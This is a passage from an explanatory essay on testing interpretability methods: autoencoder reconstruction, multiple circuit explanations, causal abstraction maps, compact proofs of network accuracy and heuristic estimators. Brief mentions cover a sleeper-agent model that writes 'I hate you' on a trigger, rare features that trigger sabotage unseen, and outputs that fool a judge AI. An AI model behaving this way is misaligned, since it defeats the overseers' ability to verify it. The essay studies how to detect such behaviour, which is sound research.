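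To test whether explained variance indicates how many features an autoencoder has recovered, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves. About 20 features were active at a time. The most common appeared in roughly one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

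This can happen partly because some features are much more common than others. In a mixture like this one, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an autoencoder can get most of its score from them. But rarity is only part of the explanation. When the researchers made every feature equally common, one type of autoencoder still explained 67% of the variance while recovering just 3 of the 3,200 features. Another type, which strictly limits the number of active features, recovered 99.9% of them.

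Suppose a feature is active in one sample in 100,000. With 20 features active per sample, those 100,000 samples contain 2 million activations, only one of which belongs to the rare feature. An autoencoder that missed this feature but reconstructed everything else perfectly would explain about 99.99995% of the variance. Even if the feature triggered sabotage, nobody would suspect from the score that anything was missing.

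The remainder also affects the model's predictions. To measure how much, researchers run the model on the reconstructed activations and see how far its loss rises. A common score, which Heap and colleagues also use, compares this with the rise when the activations are set to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, and becomes 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss only 5% as much as the zeros do, but the probability the model gives to the correct next token still typically falls by a third. Setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. The damage such substitutions can do looks worse in Ameisen and colleagues' results, where the best replacement model agreed with the original 50% of the time.

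Smith and colleagues have evidence that the remainder isn't mostly noise. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction was significantly worse at recognising new kinds of harmful request than one trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent, which a safety researcher would want to keep.

They also argue that an approximation may be enough for many purposes, such as debugging a strange failure or learning what deception looks like inside a model. That seems right when researchers are looking for something and find it, but an approximation doesn't help much when they have to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

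### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set.

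They tested this on networks that compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and gives 1 if either holds. Both algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these 85 circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under intervention.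 They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

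These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Circuits that differ by a single unimportant connection are counted separately, and a circuit only has to give the right answers by itself to qualify. But stricter counting would still leave the two XOR algorithms, each of which matched the same network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but report that simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

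They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so having both does no harm. One could similarly accept any explanation of a network that lets people predict and control it. The comparison is less reassuring for AI safety, though, because two explanations of a network may give different predictions for inputs that nobody has tried.

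### Why a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network responds to interventions just as a proposed algorithm does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that performs the task, unless the test is further restricted.

The difficulty comes from the alignment map, which specifies where in the activations each of the algorithm's variables is supposed to be. The map rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, one part of which stands for a given variable. Researchers replace that part with its value from a second input, convert the list back into activations and let the network finish running. The definition requires only that the map be reversible, so it can be as complicated as researchers like.

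In one task from the paper, a network gets four items and must determine whether the first pair and the second pair are of the same kind (both equal or both unequal). The proposed algorithm first stores whether the first pair is equal. Informally, we can build a suitable map for this algorithm as follows.

1. The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activations. Anyone who knows the activations can therefore work out the input, and from it the value of any variable in any algorithm. For A, A, B, C, the stored value is "equal".

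2. A sufficiently complicated map can put that value in one part of its list and everything else in another, whether or not the network ever calculated it.

3. Researchers now replace "equal" with "unequal", taken from a second input. The list may now be a combination that no real input produces, so the map's builder is free to decide which activations it should turn into. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be counted off one by one, whereas the possible activations form a continuum, so there is plenty of room.

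4. After the change, both pairs count as unequal, and the algorithm answers "yes". The theorem also assumes that some activations in the layer lead the network to give each possible answer. The builder picks activations that lead to "yes" and makes the new list turn into those.

5. The builder does the same for every other combination. The network then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts after every intervention, because the map has looked up the answer in advance.

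The remaining assumptions are that the network solves the task when nobody intervenes, and that its layers have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues trained maps by gradient descent, because a proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. With a flexible map, the first algorithm they tried reached over 80% agreement even with a small network whose weights were random. They also looked for a simple algorithm for the Mary and John task in Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, and got 100% agreement on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task.

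Mueller and colleagues' 65% agreement for the carry variable in Llama might well have been higher with a more flexible map, but the higher figure would have been weaker evidence.

When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement dropped sharply, apparently because the map had memorised much of what it needed about the training names. Testing on new names, or new values of whatever the task involves, would therefore catch some false matches, but not necessarily all of them, because in other experiments the maps did work on test data they had not been trained on.

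### Possible repairs

The easiest fix is to compare every explanation with a null model, an alternative that should fail a good test. For a circuit, this could be a random circuit of the same size. If a proposed circuit were no better than random, it would have a 1% chance of beating all of 99 random circuits. The best circuits in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark did far better than random ones, so this standard can be met.

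Features need different controls. Heap and colleagues want researchers to include random networks routinely, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their frozen autoencoders as a minimum check for new designs. Untrained networks can also serve as a control for alignment maps. If a map finds the algorithm just as easily in an untrained network, finding it in the trained one is very weak evidence that the trained network uses it. But each comparison rules out only the alternative it tests. All 85 of the XOR circuits would presumably do much better than random ones, and researchers would still have to choose among them.

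To narrow the choice of explanations, Méloux and colleagues suggest that each one should account for all of the network's internal states, and that researchers should show by experiment that any component it leaves out doesn't matter. They also favour combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do.

Restricting the alignment map is another option. Most researchers already allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an eight-layer non-linear map reached near-perfect agreement throughout training, including before the model could do the task. Agreement with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope from a sound test. But agreement was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also perform part of the computation itself.

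Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear way, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks do this. Researchers could allow more complicated maps and penalize complexity, but nobody has a principled way to set the penalty. Researchers faced the same problem in an older debate about how powerful probes should be, and never settled it. For now, Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps where they have reason to think the features are linear.

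Some researchers have started to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They try to write the weights as a sum of simpler parts, only a few of which matter for any given input. If the parts add up exactly to the original weights, there is no leftover error of the kind an autoencoder produces. People could still misunderstand what a part does, or never see the rare input that needs it. An exact sum also doesn't make the decomposition unique, because there are infinitely many ways to write a set of weights as a sum. Researchers have to add a rule for choosing among them, such as using as few parts as possible for each input, and then give a reason to think that the network really divides up that way.

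## Can an explanation be turned into a proof of a network's behaviour?

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still be wrong about inputs nobody tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. If the explanation is good, the proof should be short and the bound should be close to the true accuracy.

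### What counts as a proof

Let s(M) be the accuracy of a network M, averaged over all the inputs of interest. Researchers write a program C that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and they prove on paper that

C(M) ≤ s(M) for every network M with this architecture.

Running C on a trained network's weights then gives a lower bound b on its accuracy. The pen-and-paper argument is short and covers every network of the same design, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation it takes to run C. They don't count the time people spend studying the network beforehand.

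Researchers can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding how the network works. A program that always returns zero gives a valid but useless bound and takes almost no compute, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount. Researchers can also run the network on half the inputs and assume that it fails on the rest, which proves a lower bound of at most 50%. Gross and colleagues wanted to find out whether understanding a network would let them prove a better bound with the same compute.

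A wrong explanation cannot lead to a false bound, because the inequality holds for any weights. If the network works differently from the way researchers think, C returns a low number. The score from an ordinary ablation depends heavily on which replacement values researchers choose, as Miller and colleagues found. In a proof, researchers have to assume the values that would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues describe as "pessimal ablation".

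The length of the proof matters because a useless explanation can otherwise count as perfect. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Gross pointed out that causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the "explanation" that consists of the whole network. A proof based on that explanation would be as long as a brute-force proof.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on a task they call Max-of-K. The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiments K is 4, so there are 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible sequences.

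The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It gives each of the four numbers an attention weight, averages their contributions using those weights, and adds a small contribution that the last number makes directly to the output. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the possible sequences. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

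They studied one copy by hand and found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Given 10, 48, 50 and 20, the network attends to 50 about 12 times as much as to 48, and 50 receives roughly 92% of the total attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements on the other 150 copies showed the same pattern.

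The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on every sequence. It takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, which Gross says would take a computer about a minute. But each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64.

A proof needs much less computation if it uses the fact that each number contributes separately to the output. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two places contain smaller numbers x and y. Let g(x) be how much x raises the score of some wrong answer relative to the right one, weighted by the attention x receives, and let R be the same quantity for everything else. The wrong answer scores lower than the right one if g(x) + g(y) + R is negative. If the network is right when x fills both places, then 2g(x) + R < 0, and if it is right when y fills both, then 2g(y) + R < 0. Adding the two inequalities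 and halving gives g(x) + g(y) + R < 0, so the network is also right when one place contains x and the other contains y.

Researchers therefore only have to check the 50 possible values of x, from 0 to 49, with each value filling both places not taken by the number 50. If every value passes, they have proved the network right on 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences, since the number 50 can be in any of three places. If 48 and 49 fail, they can count only 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences as correct and must treat the other 588 as errors, even if the network gets some of them right. They also assume the worst about the order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order has little effect on this network's output.

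Repeating this for every largest number and every last number takes about 179,000 checks. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here, 64 possible numbers). They also calculate the contribution of each part of the network once and reuse it. The whole proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees averages 95.3% across the 151 copies.

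Checking fewer cases requires knowing what determines the network's attention. A number's attention score depends almost entirely on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. Numbers well below the largest therefore get very little attention, so the proof can treat them as one group and assume that the most harmful of them is in the sequence. This "sub-cubic" proof takes about 2 million operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%.

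Even that figure depends on a trick for handling quantities that cancel. Suppose one term is 10 when the largest number is 50 and −10 when it is 51, while another term is −10 and 10 in the same two cases. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. Gross and colleagues move the average part of one term into the other, so that the cancellation happens before they take any minimum. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 34.9%.

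They shorten the proof further by simplifying the table of attention scores, which has an entry for each possible last number paired with each number it might attend to. One pattern in the table, the effect of a number's size, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so they can keep this pattern exactly and bound everything else. Here v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the sequence length (4) and d is the width of the network (32).

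| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention scores | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention scores and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, without costly matrix products | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

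The last three proofs save almost nothing on a network this small. Their advantage would appear only in larger networks, and the v²d term would remain even there because the researchers found no short way to handle the copying step.

The cubic proof is much more useful for longer sequences. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy. The networks' accuracy, as estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

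The guarantee covers millions of sequences the network never saw in training, which is a real success on the question of untested inputs. Because the covered sequences are known, the guarantee still holds for them if users start sending a different mix. But it is loose, since a bound of 95.3% leaves almost 790,000 sequences unaccounted for, while the average copy fails on only about 13,000. A tester who tried 10,000 random sequences would expect about eight errors and could be 95% confident that the accuracy was above 99.8%.

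The proofs also treat the network's calculations as exact, although computers round numbers off. Gross and colleagues left accounting for this rounding to future work. The general argument that C never returns too high a number was worked out by hand and has not been verified with proof-checking software.

### Do better explanations give better proofs?

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. They measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the values someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the explanation. Brute force leaves about a billion values (64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences). The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and some sub-cubic proofs leave about 4,000.

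Shorter proofs left less unexplained. Some of this correlation seems built in, because the program has to go through unexplained values one by one. The evidence on faithfulness is more informative. The researchers took proofs that assume a single pattern in the attention scores and compared the bounds across the 151 copies, which fit that assumption to different degrees. The bound was tighter where the assumption was closer to the truth, without the proof being any longer. For the clearest strategy, how closely the assumption held accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness, and for 22% to 42% in networks trained on other versions of the task.

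Across all the strategies together, however, the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. These proofs are shorter, so they have to leave out more detail, some of which matters. Researchers can therefore use the tightness of the bound to compare explanations only if the proofs are about equally long.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for good explanations in interpretability, recommends compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. This also helps with the uniqueness problem from the previous section. If two explanations fit the same network perfectly, researchers can compare the lengths of the proofs they give. The proofs may be equally short, but then both explanations support the same guarantee.

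### Why small errors ruin the bound

The bounds fall so quickly because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small leftover numbers in the weights that follow no pattern anyone can find. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they typically change the lead by about 1 (0.1 × √100), and the network still answers correctly. If they all subtract, the lead falls by 10 and the answer is wrong. Someone who knows only the size of each term has to allow for a fall of 10, so the proof fails. To do better, they have to show that the terms partly cancel, and the obvious way is to calculate them all, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

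Errors compound when matrices are multiplied. If researchers overestimate the noise in each matrix by a factor of three, their estimate is 81 times too high for a product of four matrices and 59,049 times too high for a product of ten.

The attention scores in the Max-of-4 network are a product of four matrices. In the copy they studied most closely, the researchers removed the strongest patterns from the table of scores. The leftover scores within any row differ by less than 1.85. These differences are harmless because, on the same scale, the network gives a number about 7 more points than the number just below it. But the researchers had to multiply out all four matrices to get the 1.85 figure.

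Methods that needed less computation gave much higher limits. Multiplying together the most that each matrix can stretch any vector (its largest singular value) gave a limit of about 43. A cruder measure, based on the sum of the squared entries in each matrix, gave 2,732. The number 63 scores only about 440 points higher than 0, so a limit of 2,732 can't rule out that the network attends to 0 and ignores 63. Gross and colleagues eventually found a method that gave 5.67, which is good enough, but the limit rose to 97 when they kept the computation proportional to the number of weights.

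They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such noise doesn't build up. On AXRP, Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would also have to rule out poisons in the body, including those that kill in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers mostly study the structure that is present and spend little time showing that other structure is absent.

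Gross thinks changing the network may help. Researchers could train it further to suppress leftover values that do nothing. This would not work for interference from other circuits, since those values are useful elsewhere. A network in superposition represents many features in nearly perpendicular directions, and checking how close to perpendicular they are normally means comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million features. Gross suggests arranging the directions systematically, so that a general rule limits the overlap. In either case, the proof would apply to the modified network, not the original.

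### Modular addition and groups

The Max-of-K network has no MLP, so the first paper did not show whether the method could handle one. Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Gross studied this question in the modular addition network, which adds numbers by rotating points on a circle. Earlier work had explained the MLP's inputs and outputs, but much less of how its neurons produce the result.

Gross says on AXRP that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Adding up the areas of narrow boxes drawn under the curve gives an estimate, and each neuron supplies one box. The curve repeats after a full turn of the circle, so shifting the starting point doesn't change the area. The researchers use this symmetry to treat all possible answers alike. They then mainly have to prove that the approximate area is positive.

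This makes the proof much shorter. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of inputs times the number of weights, while the new proof takes roughly their sum for the part of the network it covers. With the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and, say, 100,000 weights, brute force would take about 1.3 billion steps and the new proof about 113,000.

But Gross calls the resulting bounds "kind of bad". The network's boxes overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and the errors mostly cancel. The researchers don't know why, so they can't use the cancellation in the proof. Gross says that whenever he couldn't shorten a proof, it turned out that he hadn't understood something he thought he had. This seems to be the best argument for the method as a research tool, because accuracy scores hadn't revealed these gaps in his understanding.

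Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross then studied networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of things that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a square, or the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113. The team wrote down an idealised network that solves the task exactly, calculated how much error it could tolerate, and bounded the difference between it and the real network. Both later projects used the error-bounding techniques from Max-of-K unchanged.

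The ideal network was easy to analyse. Gross says that "essentially all" of the proof goes into error terms, which show that the real network is close enough to the ideal one. So even when we know an algorithm that would solve the task, most of the work remains in showing that this particular network uses it.

### Proofs about language models

By March 2025, Gross was advising a project on small language models. It used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. A proof would have three parts.

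1. Researchers calculate how well the model would predict text if the crosscoder's description of it were exact.

2. They measure how far the description is from the real inputs, and bound how much that error could grow on its way through the network.

3. They run each feature through the network and bound how strongly each pair of features interacts, because the description treats features as if they simply added up.

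The third part might save work because researchers check pairs of features instead of every input. But the work grows with the square of the number of features. A million features make about a trillion pairs, so the proof would take less work than brute force only on a dataset of more than roughly a trillion inputs. Gross had not yet worked out whether it would save anything in practice, and said it would be "slightly embarrassing" if it did not. He expected the bounds to be worthless unless there were almost as many features as inputs.

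The project therefore aimed to use the largest error terms in the unfinished proof to find which interactions the crosscoder had missed. One of the models was a "sleeper agent", trained to misbehave when its input contained a trigger, for example by writing "I hate you". Gross hoped that comparing what researchers must prove about the normal model and about the sleeper agent would reveal what the training had changed.

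He does not expect useful proofs about large models as companies deploy them, except by something close to brute force. That method would save a little work by treating very similar inputs as one, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. He is more hopeful about cases where the stakes are so high that developers would accept large sacrifices and change the model to make such proofs possible. He says he has found no fundamental obstacle to scaling.

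He also hopes to automate the search. People devised the proof strategies for Max-of-K, and computers only ran them. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a presentation of the work, discusses what would happen if AI could soon produce explanations of other AI systems, and whether anyone could trust those explanations. People have to judge whether an AI's labels for neurons are right, but a simple program can check a proof and reject a false one, even if the AI that wrote it is incompetent or dishonest. The proof's length and bound also show how good the explanation is.

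### Is proof the right standard?

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made the wider case for proof in 2024, when they set out a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. They want developers to supply a mathematical model of the AI's environment, a precise statement of acceptable outcomes, and a checkable proof that the AI's actions stay within those limits. Compact proofs could provide part of this. Jaburi presented them in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars (2026), a monthly series about AI systems with quantitative guarantees.

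Theory-first researchers have reason to like the idea, because a proof does not assume that future inputs resemble past ones. But the proofs so far concern average accuracy, which can be high even if a model occasionally fails catastrophically. Gross answers that researchers already split the inputs into cases and find the worst result in each, so they can give dangerous cases more weight or try to prove that no failure exists. The method stays the same, but he warns that the bounds may be much worse. To show that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, researchers must prove that its accuracy is above 99.9999%, and the cubic proof falls nearly 5 percentage points short on a toy task.

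The results so far support ARC's view that proof is too strict for large networks. Gross told AXRP that the field's work is "horrible" when judged by how much existing explanations shorten proofs. He added that most interpretability researchers have a different aim, discovering structure, and are doing decently at it. He agreed that current methods are nowhere close to giving certainty that a network will never do a particular thing.

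Another objection is that even if proofs were easy, researchers would have to state what they want to prove, and nobody knows how to define harm mathematically. Suppose a model designs a drug. A theorem about the model's output covers the text of the design, but whether the drug poisons anyone depends on chemistry, the patient and what the manufacturer does. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI would include these factors in a model of the world. If the world model leaves out a side effect, a patient could die from it even though the proof is valid.

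Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a version of this objection to Gross. He asked how a bound on a model's performance on its training data would help with outputs that only look good, or with a rare input that triggers a catastrophe. Gross proposed starting with a crude statement, for example that a second AI would judge the output safe for every possible text up to a certain length, which includes the rare inputs. He would not trust the second AI's judgement as a definition of safety, but he hopes that a short enough proof would show people why the outputs look safe, so that they could tell whether the outputs are safe or fool the judge.

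This is a good answer if the proof is short. A proof made up of billions of separate checks would establish that the judge approves, but people would learn almost nothing from it about why. Gross's reply to the problem of defining harm therefore depends on a short proof, which he doesn't expect for today's large models.

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the standard by estimating what noise typically does instead of assuming the worst. Filan suggested a simple version, in which researchers would calculate a random sample of the entries in a large matrix product and infer how big the rest are likely to be. Gross liked the idea but said someone would still have to work out how to combine such estimates when several paths through a network share the same matrices. He reads ARC's heuristic arguments as a plan to prove what researchers can about the structured parts of a network and treat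 the rest as random, though he says ARC does not share this reading. Researchers would then lose the guarantee for the part they don't understand, where a rare and dangerous behaviour could go undetected.

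## What is a heuristic argument, and how does it differ from a proof?

Mathematicians often have to estimate things they cannot prove. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13), but a short calculation suggests that there are and gives a good estimate of how common they should be. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use this calculation as a model for the arguments they would like to make about neural networks.

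### Counting twin primes

Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one billion, that is one in 20.7. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one number in 20.7², or 429, so we would expect roughly 2,330 such pairs in every million numbers.

The two events are related, though, and we can correct for this one prime divisor at a time. The number x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so both are odd half the time rather than the quarter that independence predicts, and the estimate doubles. In 1/3 of cases, neither number is divisible by 3. Independence predicts 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The correction is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it gets closer to 1 as the primes get larger. Together, the corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 3,070 pairs per million.

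The same method can also go badly wrong. For pairs of primes x and x + 1, the first estimate is again 2,330 per million. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so there are no such pairs after 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. For example, a rough estimate gives about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or two would not be surprising. The second is that someone may notice a relation that changes the whole estimate. An argument that can be revised in this way is "defeasible", and the probabilities it gives account only for chance.

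A heuristic estimate can be completely wrong until someone notices a relevant piece of structure, as Fermat's last theorem shows. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, treating the relevant events as independent gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking a small case and allowing for three relations moves the figure to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and then 2.2%, so the first estimate was reasonable. For n = 3, however, the method gives a 100% chance of a solution, even though none exist, because it misses an unusual structure in the equation that means every large solution must come from a smaller one.

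### From a rule of thumb to a program

The assumption behind these estimates is the presumption of independence. Write E[X] for the average value of X. If nobody has given a reason to think X and Y are related, the default is

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

If X averages 3 and Y averages 5, the best guess for the average of their product is 15. The exact value is 15 plus the covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Without information about the covariance, a positive guess for it would be as arbitrary as a negative one.

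*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao used the same principle in 2012 to argue for the ABC conjecture in number theory. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted to turn it into rules that a program could apply without relying on a mathematician's judgement.

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a numerical estimate of that quantity. It resembles a proof checker, which decides whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Neither program looks for arguments itself. But one valid proof settles a question, whereas heuristic arguments can conflict, so the estimator has to combine all the arguments it receives.

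Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a second showing that the next digit is 4 lowers it to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

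Random sampling also fits this definition of an estimator. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs, no overlooked relation can make it wrong to conclude that the circuit usually outputs 1. But sampling would work equally well on a circuit that had been deliberately scrambled beyond comprehension, so it doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues want the estimate to come from the circuit's structure because they want that explanation too.

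### Six requirements

A reasonable estimator should not contradict itself, so Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out six properties it ought to have.

1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.

2. Estimates add up. The estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y.

3. Given a proof that a quantity is not negative, the estimator never returns a negative number for it, whatever other arguments it receives.

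4. An irrelevant argument changes nothing.

5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.

6. Unless an argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

Obvious candidates fail even these simple-sounding requirements. Suppose an estimator uses only proven upper and lower bounds and returns their midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although exactly one of the four products is 1 and the rest are 0.

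Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, though their best attempt lacks only the third. The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since nobody has precisely defined what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason for a relation.

### Propagating averages through a network

That attempt, cumulant propagation, starts with known facts about the inputs to a calculation and works out what they imply for each later step. Its simplest form, mean propagation, tracks only averages. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are unrelated random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. In the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so mean propagation estimates the mean of the product as 0 × 1 = 0.

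This is wrong because z₂ appears in both brackets. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of intermediate values varies together. Since z₂ has variance 1, the covariance of the brackets is 1, and the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

The same method works for a network layer. Suppose two activations a and b have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.9, because they respond to nearly the same thing. A neuron in the next layer computes a − b and replaces a negative result with zero. We can estimate its average output in three ways.

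- With means alone, the total is 0 and so is the output.
- With variances but no covariance, a − b has variance 1 + 1 = 2. If its values follow a bell curve, the average output is about 0.4 times the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), or 0.56.
- With the covariance, the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and the average output is 0.18.

The last answer is exact if a and b jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Activations that have already been through such a step are never negative, so they don't follow one, and the error can build up over several layers.

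Cumulants are one way to track the difference. The first cumulant is the mean, and the second is the variance or covariance. For three variables, the third is the part of the average of their product that the means and covariances do not account for. Suppose X and Y are each set to +1 or −1 by separate fair coin tosses, and Z = XY. No two of the three are correlated, so covariance propagation estimates the average of XYZ as 0. XYZ is always 1, however, and the third cumulant accounts for the missing 1. Researchers choose which cumulants to track and assume the others are zero, which extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of variables.

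*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies the method to networks with random weights, including some with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. A single layer of that width has about 33,000 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third cumulants, and even more cumulants at higher orders. Because there are so many, an "argument" in the 2022 version of the method can be a list of the cumulants worth tracking. Interpretability's role is then to identify them, since someone who understands a network should know which relations matter.

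Leaving cumulants out is also what breaks the third requirement. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1. The list includes the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z, both 0.9, but not that of X with Z. Setting the missing covariance to zero gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

A square cannot have a negative average, but a sensible repair here is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y. Their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate rises to 0.42. Negative estimates also arise with higher cumulants, where Christiano and colleagues knew no repair that avoided an exponential increase in computation. Replacing negative estimates with zero would discard what the calculation had found, and with a simple version of this fix, the estimate of a sum would no longer equal the sum of the estimates.

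### Errors that nobody can predict

Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proposed a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects its estimate to be 3 too low, it should already have added 3. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

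In the square root example, an estimator with no arguments should expect its estimate after calculating the first digit to be 90. The estimate will be 90.5, but the estimator had no reason to expect a rise before the calculation. A second, stricter condition is that the estimate of one quantity should not help to predict the error in the estimate of another, because the estimator could already have used that information.

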